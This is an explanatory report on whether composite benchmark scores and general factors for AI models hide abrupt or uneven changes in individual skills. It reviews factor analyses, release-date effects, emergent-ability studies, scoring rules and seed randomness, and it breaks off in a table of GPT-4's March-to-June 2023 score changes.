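A model scores high on this component if it is better at long practical tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than expected for its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a long programming job by itself.

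#### Filling in the missing scores

PCA needs a complete table of scores, but nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It converted each score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and then estimated the missing scores. For each one, it found the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaged their scores on the benchmark in question, giving closer matches more weight.

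This method assumes that a model would score much like similar models on the tests it hasn't taken. If a model were unusually bad at understanding video but nobody had tested it, the program would fill in an ordinary score. The estimates therefore tend to make profiles look more regular than they are. They could also have strengthened the Claude pattern, because the models most similar to one Claude model are often other Claude models, so a few real results could influence estimates across the family. Repeating the analysis on a smaller table without gaps would show how much this matters.

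### How many factors other studies found

Factor analysis resembles PCA but sets aside the part of each score that no other benchmark shares. Some studies that use it find one factor and others find several. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models on 27 tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

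The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different rules for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule than parallel analysis. The choice of benchmarks matters too, because an analysis that includes only two of eight kinds of test can't find a separate factor for each of the eight.

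Another approach is to ask how many numbers per model are needed to predict its missing scores. Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few principal components could predict models' performance on other tasks, including agentic ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and predicted hidden scores best with two components. The first tracked general capability and correlated positively with 131 of the benchmarks. The second separated subject areas, a distinction that a single composite score leaves out.

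### One deep ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all the work.

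Benchmark scores may rise together because one general ability underlies them, or because developers happen to improve many skills at once. Either would produce nearly the same table of scores. If there is one general ability, a rise in the composite score means that even untested skills have probably improved. If developers are improving separate skills, the rise is evidence only about the skills they worked on, and one skill could jump or stall whenever a developer changed its priorities.

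The history of AI includes evidence for both views. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, though such training could improve other skills too.

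A better test would check whether general capability predicts scores on an unusual task that no developer had trained for. Outsiders can't easily find such a task, because they don't know what the models were trained on. The two worlds are also extremes. In between, training on one task could improve related skills a lot and distant ones only a little, and the composite would then predict some skills better than others.

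### How much of the agreement comes from release dates

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to late 2025. In the same way, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would be very highly correlated in a group of people aged 4 to 40, mainly because the adults would beat the small children at all three.

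To see how strong this effect can be, suppose developers improve each of ten otherwise unrelated skills by 10 points a year. Among models released on the same day, scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points and are uncorrelated across skills. The table shows what a researcher would find if release dates were spread evenly over different periods.

| Period covered | Correlation between two skills | First component's share |
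|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 | 86% |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 61% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 17% |

The researcher would find a dominant general factor in four years of models, but it would nearly disappear if the data covered only six months. The composite would still be a good measure of progress over the four years, since every skill improved. It would be almost useless for telling which of two models from the same month was better at a given skill.

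Strong correlations don't rule out abrupt changes either. In the earlier example, 20 skills switch on one at a time across 21 monthly models. Every pair of skills is positively correlated, and running PCA on the models would give a first component that captures 52.5% of the variation, with all its weights positive. Epoch AI's first component looks much the same. The similarity doesn't show that real skills switch on this way, but Epoch AI's result is consistent with both this pattern and smooth improvement in one shared ability.

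#### Adjusting for date and size

Zhu measured the effect of release dates in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. A curve based on release date alone explained about half the differences in models' scores on that factor.

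Zhu then removed the part of every benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so this sample can't establish how much of the factor is due to release date, or even that the drop is real. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Parallel analysis still found exactly one factor after the adjustment.

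The factor that remains after adjusting for release date is evidence that date doesn't fully explain the agreement between benchmarks. However, this factor may partly reflect the difference between large and small models. Adjusting for date doesn't remove that difference, because developers often release a flagship model and a smaller, cheaper version at about the same time, and the flagship usually scores higher on every benchmark.

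Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor was largely a proxy for model size. He tested this on a leaderboard of open models, whose parameter counts are public. According to Zhu, the average correlation between Kearns's benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. That is still clearly positive and close to the correlation between human ability tests, but it would make a composite score a rough guide to any one skill.

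Newer and larger models are better, so removing the effects of date and size also removes some real differences in ability, and the adjusted correlations are not the "true" ones. They are useful to a buyer choosing between two similar models from the same month, while the unadjusted correlations are more relevant to long-run progress. A more direct check for the buyer would use only flagship models from the same few months, though there may be too few of them to estimate correlations well.

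#### Predicting a test the composite hasn't seen

Zhu also tested how well composites predict scores on a benchmark they exclude. He left out four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from the other 11. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the left-out scores. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%.

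The average predicted models' scores much better than date and scale did. The three factors, which use two more numbers per model, predicted only slightly better than the average. That advantage was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the average did better. The average still typically missed by 0.47 of a standard deviation, or about 9.5 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 8.7 points for the three factors. A composite this accurate would often fail to show that a model was ten points better or worse at a skill than expected.

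### A version of the ECI with four abilities

A September 2026 extension of the ECI provides stronger evidence against using a single number. It uses multidimensional item response theory to give each model four ability scores instead of one. The designers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests.

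The designers tested how well each of the two versions predicted scores left out of the fit. The four-ability version did better by about 1,000 points on their measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 33. This improvement is far too large to be due to chance, and it looks very different from the small gain Zhu found with three factors.

Much of the difference may come from the nine groups of human test-takers in the data, which range from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find the visual puzzles easy and do no better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ability score can rank both people and models correctly on both tests, so the one-number version was bound to fit the data poorly. The result is good evidence that AI models and people have different strengths and weaknesses, but weaker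 evidence that four numbers are needed to compare AI models with each other. A fit without the human groups would answer that question better.

The data are also thin, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six for the average test-taker. Many different sets of abilities fit these scores equally well, so without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program gave different results. The designers therefore required that experts be at least as good as average adults at everything, and favoured solutions in which each new model in a family was better than the last. Even with these constraints, four of the ten final runs reached a second solution, which placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently but barely changed the positions of the leading models.

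The nudge towards improvement makes losses harder to detect. A new model can still score below its predecessor if the data clearly support this, but a model with few scores will tend to appear better than the last one whether or not it is. A plateau or loss in the ability based on older question-and-answer tests would also go unnoticed, because nobody has run the tests that define it on the leading models.

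### Differences inside a single benchmark

Many benchmarks combine several subjects. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson argue that reporting a single score loses little information for at least one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering eight broad subject areas. They tested 29 models on 428 of its questions. If the subjects required separate abilities, questions on the same subject should have shown similar patterns of right and wrong answers across models, but subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in those patterns.

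The finding that a single general factor accounts for 99.8% of the shared variation is much weaker evidence for one general ability than it sounds. The figure comes from a statistical model that assumes one ability, and the formula gives a value near 100% for any long test. If every question had a correlation of only 0.3 with the general factor, 428 questions would still produce a figure of about 98%. The correlations between subject scores and total scores are more informative. For the four largest subjects, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, which leaves room for some real differences between subjects as well as noise.

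#### HARMONY

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, reached a less favourable conclusion about averages. They examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks using 36 open models. They grouped questions on which a model's predicted answers followed similar patterns, rather than using subject labels. Their measure, HARMONY, is high when many of these groups have accuracies close to the benchmark's average.

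The calculation starts with each group's share of the questions. It reduces that share if the model's accuracy on the group is far from its overall accuracy, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these adjusted shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value. In symbols, for k groups with sizes wᵢ and accuracies aᵢ,

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × e^(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

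HARMONY = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here μ is the overall accuracy, and b measures how widely the group accuracies vary. HARMONY is 1 when the adjusted shares are all equal and approaches 0 when one group accounts for nearly all of the total.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether a low HARMONY value signals an unreliable average by removing questions that were very similar to others and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions with high HARMONY, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. They had removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which could by itself have caused larger changes, but the pattern held when they removed the same fraction from every benchmark.

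The BoolQ result is consistent with the accuracies of individual groups of questions. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 89.3% on BoolQ and scored between 86.1% and 93.6% on each of the ten groups, so the average describes every group fairly well.

HARMONY is seriously limited as a measure of unevenness. Doubling all the differences in accuracy between groups usually leaves the score unchanged, because b grows with the spread of the accuracies. The score can also be low when the model does equally well on every group, because the groups differ in size.

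| Invented benchmark | Accuracy in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal groups | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 0.87 |
| Five equal groups | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.87 |
| Two groups, with 90% and 10% of the questions | 80, 80 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the accuracy on each group equals the average, yet that benchmark has the lowest HARMONY. HARMONY is therefore more useful for detecting that one kind of question dominates a benchmark than for estimating how much the average hides. Publishing the accuracy on each group avoids this problem.

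Group results can also be misleading if the groups are small. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen3-14B on the electromagnetism questions of a college physics test, by 83.3% to 66.7%, even though its overall score was lower. The percentages imply only six electromagnetism questions, so the smaller model won by one question. It also won in special relativity, by two questions out of 14.

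A larger difference in the same results shows how an average can hide uneven progress. The overall score rose 12 points from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B (57.8% to 69.6%). More than half of the extra correct answers came from one group of 17 questions on physical phenomena, where accuracy rose from 17.6% to 58.8%. That 41-point rise is about 2.7 times its standard error. It would be convincing if somebody had chosen the group in advance, but it is less convincing because it is the largest of seven changes.

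#### Models with nearly equal totals

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* used far more questions, so chance is less of a problem. It compared 15 open models on 32,954 English questions and selected pairs whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other. The median difference in overall accuracy between paired models was 1.24 points. For each pair, the paper also averaged the size of the gap in each subject, regardless of which model scored higher. Across pairs, this average had a median of 4.70 points and a maximum of 8.46.

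If the questions were divided equally among the six subjects, the sampling error in each difference would be about one point, which explains only a small part of these gaps. Two models with nearly the same total typically differed by almost four times as much in the average subject. A five-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, though it may not matter to a casual user.

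The differences can also change which model a buyer should choose. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general mix of subjects, but Qwen3-30B ranked first on a test the researchers built for an English-language legal chatbot.

### How a strong general factor can miss one skill

Suppose 19 of 20 benchmarks rank and space the models in exactly the same way, and the twentieth is unrelated to them. The first component would capture 95% of the variation, but a composite based on it would provide no information about the twentieth skill. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 95.25%, for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. All 23 tasks probably follow the main pattern closely, but the percentage alone doesn't rule out one exception.

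Real composite scores track some benchmarks much more closely than others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and the individual benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46, even though the ECI uses all these benchmarks as inputs.

Parallel analysis is also poor at finding isolated skills. It measures a component's size in units of one benchmark's variation, so a benchmark unrelated to all the others forms a component of size 1. In Zhu's data, a second component needed a size of at least 1.57 to count as more than chance. Two benchmarks that shared a separate skill and correlated at 0.5 would reach only 1.5. A finding of "one factor" therefore means that no large group of benchmarks departs from the general pattern, but one or two could still depart from it completely.

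A jump by one model is even harder to see. Suppose one model in a table of 96 models and 12 benchmarks scores three standard deviations higher on one test than its composite predicts. That residual is very large, but it accounts for only about 0.8% of the variation in the whole table, so the first component would look almost as dominant as before.

Some skills don't affect these analyses. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that a set of benchmarks can reveal an ability only if some test measures it and the models differ in it. If every model scores zero on a dangerous task, that task adds no variation to the scores, so their correlations can't show whether the composite would predict the first success.

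## Experiments on training and scale: are the jumps in single skills real

Score tables for public models can't show how a skill developed, because developers change model size, data and training methods together and often keep the details private. Researchers who train their own models know these details and can test a model at many points during training.

### BIG-bench and "emergent abilities"

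In 2022, a large group of researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. To describe how scores change as models grow, they devised two measures, both of which start with the scores of a family of models in order of size. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. The "changes" are the differences between each model and the next:

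linearity = I / √(mean of the squared changes)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared changes)

One very large change raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a sudden gain produces low linearity and high breakthroughness. The table uses invented scores.

| Scores of five models, smallest first | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4.0 | 4 |
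| 10, 12, 14, 16, 50 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14, 50 | 2.2 | 10 |

The last row has the largest jump, 36 points, but only half the breakthroughness of the row above, because the small models' scores vary more. High breakthroughness is a reason to look at the curve, but it partly measures how flat the curve is outside the jump.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from BIG-bench and other published tests. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In a typical example, scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it.

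| Test | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, judging the meaning of a word | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

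The size at which an ability appears can vary between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, were close to guessing despite being at least twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. The jumps may also look sharper than they were because each family included only a few model sizes. On Word in Context, PaLM improved somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and a gradual rise over that ninefold range would have looked the same as a sudden jump.

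*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) quotes earlier work saying that general performance is predictable, while performance on a specific task can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". A composite score would hide such a jump. However, MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, and it stayed flat and then rose. If the subjects had tested unrelated skills that arrived at different model sizes, the average would have risen gradually, so the subjects probably had something in common that the smaller models lacked.

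### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, p¹⁰ rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
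|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.5 |

The middle column looks like an emergent ability, while the last column falls steadily. A short test makes the contrast stronger, because a model in the top row would usually get none of 100 questions right, and a tester might conclude that it had no ability. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's errors tend to cluster in the same answers, more of its answers are completely right, and the exact-match score rises less sharply.

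"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in skill come from the choice of metric. It used four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On longer answers, performance seemed to jump with model size when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

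Because the outputs stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the scoring rule produced the apparent jump in arithmetic. The evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth is weaker, because the curve has only four points and none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-bench appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, or multiple choice with credit only when the model gives the right option the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those rules. If most did, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the rules had no effect. In a more direct check, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities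 are from the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their test scores stayed flat. But they considered strict scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label rather than write a long answer.

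Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, but it applies to each question separately. A sharp rise in the total score therefore requires many answers to switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

#### When only the whole answer is useful

A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model's accuracy on each digit may improve gradually while its usefulness increases suddenly. Both descriptions of its progress are correct. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point, that the dispute over whether such jumps are real is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

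This matters for composites because many of their tests use strict scoring, as AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode do. The table below applies the same formula to five invented tests that require answers of different lengths. The model's error rate per token halves with each row.

| Errors per token | 1 token | 3 tokens | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 100 tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
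| 20% | 80 | 51 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10% | 90 | 73 | 35 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| 5% | 95 | 86 | 60 | 21 | 1 | 53 |
| 2.5% | 98 | 93 | 78 | 47 | 8 | 65 |
| 1.25% | 99 | 96 | 88 | 69 | 28 | 76 |

The mean rises by about 12 points each time, even though the 100-token score stays near zero for three rows and then climbs to 28. The composite tracks the steady improvement in per-token accuracy well, but it is a poor guide to when the model will start finishing long tasks, which a user or a safety researcher may need to know.

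### Thresholds that remain on finer measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under finer measures, which is evidence that scoring rules do not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the three main models, which had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, after about every 43 billion tokens of training.

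"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compared models' scores on 12 tests with their loss on the training text instead of their size. At the same loss, models of different sizes had nearly the same scores. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start as loss fell. The other four tests were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually rose.

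While the loss was above 2.2, an average of all 12 test scores would have hidden the plateau in four of them, because the other eight were improving and would have raised the average.

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model assigned to the right answer and the Brier score. The threshold still appeared. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this did not reflect better knowledge of the answers.

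For example, on a question with four options, their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors of the four probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gives one option 100%, and is right a quarter of the time, averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither does better than guessing. A model that slowly became less overconfident would therefore seem to improve smoothly without getting better at picking the right answer. This might explain some of LaMDA's smooth curves, although nobody seems to have checked.

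What models learn at the threshold is less clear. One suggestion is that they learn the multiple-choice format, including how to answer with a letter. That would explain why so many MMLU subjects improve together, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start in the same models. Du and colleagues suspect it did so because it is easier, since RACE provides a passage to read while MMLU requires knowledge. Learning the format also wouldn't explain the threshold on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

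The result is better evidence that improvement starts suddenly than that scores jump, because scores rose gradually after the threshold. It covers only two of the four tests on which improvement started late, because the researchers did not try continuous measures on the mathematics problems. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

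*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, change together. The changes are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one scoring rule. The finding supports abrupt learning more than jumps in test scores, because a small model can change the kind of text it writes without gaining a new ability on a benchmark.

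### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score can also hide changes within a single test. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models from many families on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten equal groups by difficulty and tracked performance on each group as training compute increased. They measured performance with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability a model assigns to the right answer relative to the other options.

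As models grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Among the smaller models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled, so the total score hardly changed. It began to climb steeply when performance on the easy questions stopped falling and both groups improved together. On this account, the total hides real losses before the jump, and the jump occurs partly because the gains and losses no longer cancel.

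One of the hard questions shows why a larger model might do worse for a while. The question is in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy, but the smaller models gave it a probability of only 18%. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses.

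Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty is a serious weakness. They call a question easy if the models below the threshold did well on it. Suppose the smallest models spread their probabilities evenly across the options, and somewhat larger ones favor some options without knowing the answers. Questions where the favored option happens to be right will count as easy, and the others as hard. Scores in the two groups will then move apart even if no model has learned any of the answers.

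This worry applies to their example of an easy question, which asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Most people would not find that easy. The small models gave 44% to the right answer, which was the first option, and progressively less to the second, third and fourth. They may have known the answer, but a preference for early options would produce the same pattern. Sorting the questions by how well people answer them would be a better test.

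Wu and Lo also used the opposing trends to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions using only models below the threshold, extended both curves, and averaged them. On MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a standard S-curve fitted to the total did not. The forecast was not fully blind, because they chose the threshold by eye and the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern. The result is still a practical reason to keep the groups separate, since it is hard to predict from a flat total when it will start to rise.

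The results partly support both sides of the dispute over scoring. With the continuous measure, performance appeared to improve smoothly on a Persian question-answering task, but it still rose sharply on MMLU and the arithmetic task.

### Training the same model many times

Most studies train only one model of each size, but training it again with a different random seed might give a different result. The seed is a number that sets the model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined how much the seed matters for skills that seem to jump.

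In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

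A researcher who trained one network of each size could therefore find either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues used BIG-bench's measures to pick the seed with the highest linearity and the seed with the highest breakthroughness on a counting task. The task and training method were the same, but one curve rose steadily and the other jumped.

An experiment on grammar shows that averaging can make different results look alike. The networks had to turn statements into questions, and could follow either the correct English rule or a simpler one that gave wrong answers on the test. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70 of 100 six-layer networks had learned the correct rule and 30 the simpler one, their average would also have been 70%, even though none of them would have scored close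 to that.

The average can also hide improvement. On the counting task, making the networks wider at first lowered their average accuracy, but only because fewer of them learned the skill. The networks that did learn it kept improving with width.

#### Language models

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took one that was already trained, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They made 80 versions and trained each on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the versions split into two groups. One still scored near zero, and the other scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would get. Above 20%, all the versions scored around 25%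 or higher.

The two groups appeared in the probability of the right answer as well as in accuracy, and a statistical test showed that the split was unlikely to be due to chance. The overall training loss was smooth and did not split into groups, so it hid a large difference between models in one skill.

The experiment is good evidence against the view that continuous measures always remove jumps. However, the groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the right format, and the models had already been through one full round of training. The experiment does not show that models trained from scratch would differ as much in their knowledge of law or medicine.

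*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, through ordinary training, with ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared sharply and at unpredictable times, when the model learned which earlier words to use for a task. Researchers can observe this pattern inside the network. An internal change at the same moment as a jump in the test score is stronger evidence that the jump is real than the score alone.

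Chance affects a composite much less than it affects a single skill. Suppose that for models of a certain size, each of 100 unrelated skills has an even chance of appearing during training, and the composite is the percentage that appear. In about 95% of training runs, the composite would be between 40 and 60. A forecaster could predict the composite fairly well but could only guess whether a particular skill would appear. Two training runs with the same composite would typically differ on about half the skills. If the skills depended on one another, the composite would vary more.

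### How often a single task is predictable

All the experiments so far looked at tasks that somebody had reason to find interesting, so they can't show how common irregular improvement is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at a broader set of 46 tasks, using results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 after training models of different sizes on several collections of text.

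For each task, Lourie and colleagues asked whether performance followed a simple curve,

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is performance on the task, x measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen, and a, b and c are constants. If the curve fits, a developer can test small models and estimate how a large one will do. It fitted 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shape that would be hard to predict from small models.

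By contrast, Du and colleagues report that Gadre's team could fit a power law to the error averaged over many tasks. So in the same project, the average error followed a regular trend even though the error on most individual tasks did not. The average may not have included all 46 tasks.

Of the 61% of tasks that didn't fit, only the S-shaped group resembles an abrupt breakthrough. A noisy curve may come from a test with too few questions. The tasks on which larger models did worse are a clearer reason for caution about averages, because gains on other tasks could easily hide those losses.

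Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, in which Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects used different prompts and different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend among the first project's more varied models but not in the second project, whose models were too similar in overall quality to reveal one.

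Even the choice of text used to measure how well a model predicts can affect the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured prediction on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The 39% figure therefore describes one project's models, tests and settings. It is good evidence that irregular tasks are common, but not an estimate of how often a frontier developer would encounter one.

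### From small models to frontier systems

The models in the controlled experiments were small compared with the systems people now use. The largest that Du and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and the Pythia models trained with ten seeds each had no more than 410 million. The skills were also basic by current standards. For example, these models could not be counted on to answer in the right multiple-choice format, as a leading model in 2026 can.

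The calculation that links accuracy on each token to a completely correct answer works for any model, regardless of size. But how often a smooth average contains abrupt changes, and in which skills, could be very different in large models.

Chance may matter less as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found that the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the multiple-choice format from a data mixture on which training runs of the smaller model had split into two groups. But larger models also attempt harder tasks, and chance may still decide whether they learn skills at the edge of their ability. Developers usually have only one full training run of a frontier model, so outsiders can't tell whether the model lacks a skill because it couldn't learn it or because of chance.

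Tests on small models can even make a training method look harmful when it helps larger ones. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which models received extra training on tasks phrased as instructions and were then tested on new tasks. The training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and improved those with about 100 billion. Another team soon produced a similar improvement in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, so size was not the only factor.

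The biggest gap in these experiments is that they did not follow separate skills through reinforcement learning, which developers use after a model has learned to predict text. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. The argument that abilities improve smoothly even when strict scoring shows jumps relies on the loss falling smoothly in the earlier stage. That doesn't guarantee that a skill developers later reward directly will also improve smoothly, or that the skills they don't reward won't get worse.

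Developers could check whether these jumps are real by testing many skills on the copies of a model they already save during training, with the same questions and settings for each copy. Scoring the answers both with and without partial credit would help separate a real jump from one that the scoring rule produced. Developers could also estimate the role of chance without repeating the whole run, by restarting its last stage from the same saved copy with several random seeds.

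## Testing successive versions on the same questions: gains and losses that cancel

Outsiders can't watch a frontier model's skills develop during training, but they can test each released version on the same questions. If the mean score on 1,000 questions rises by two percentage points, the new version may have gained 20 correct answers and lost none, or it may have gained 100 and lost 80. Only the results for individual questions show which happened.

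### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then the strongest model in ChatGPT. Some of its scores rose from March to June, and others fell.

| Task | March, % correct | June, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
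| Counting "happy numbers", a number puzzle | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Multi-step questions, using search software | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Coding problems, running the output exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 |
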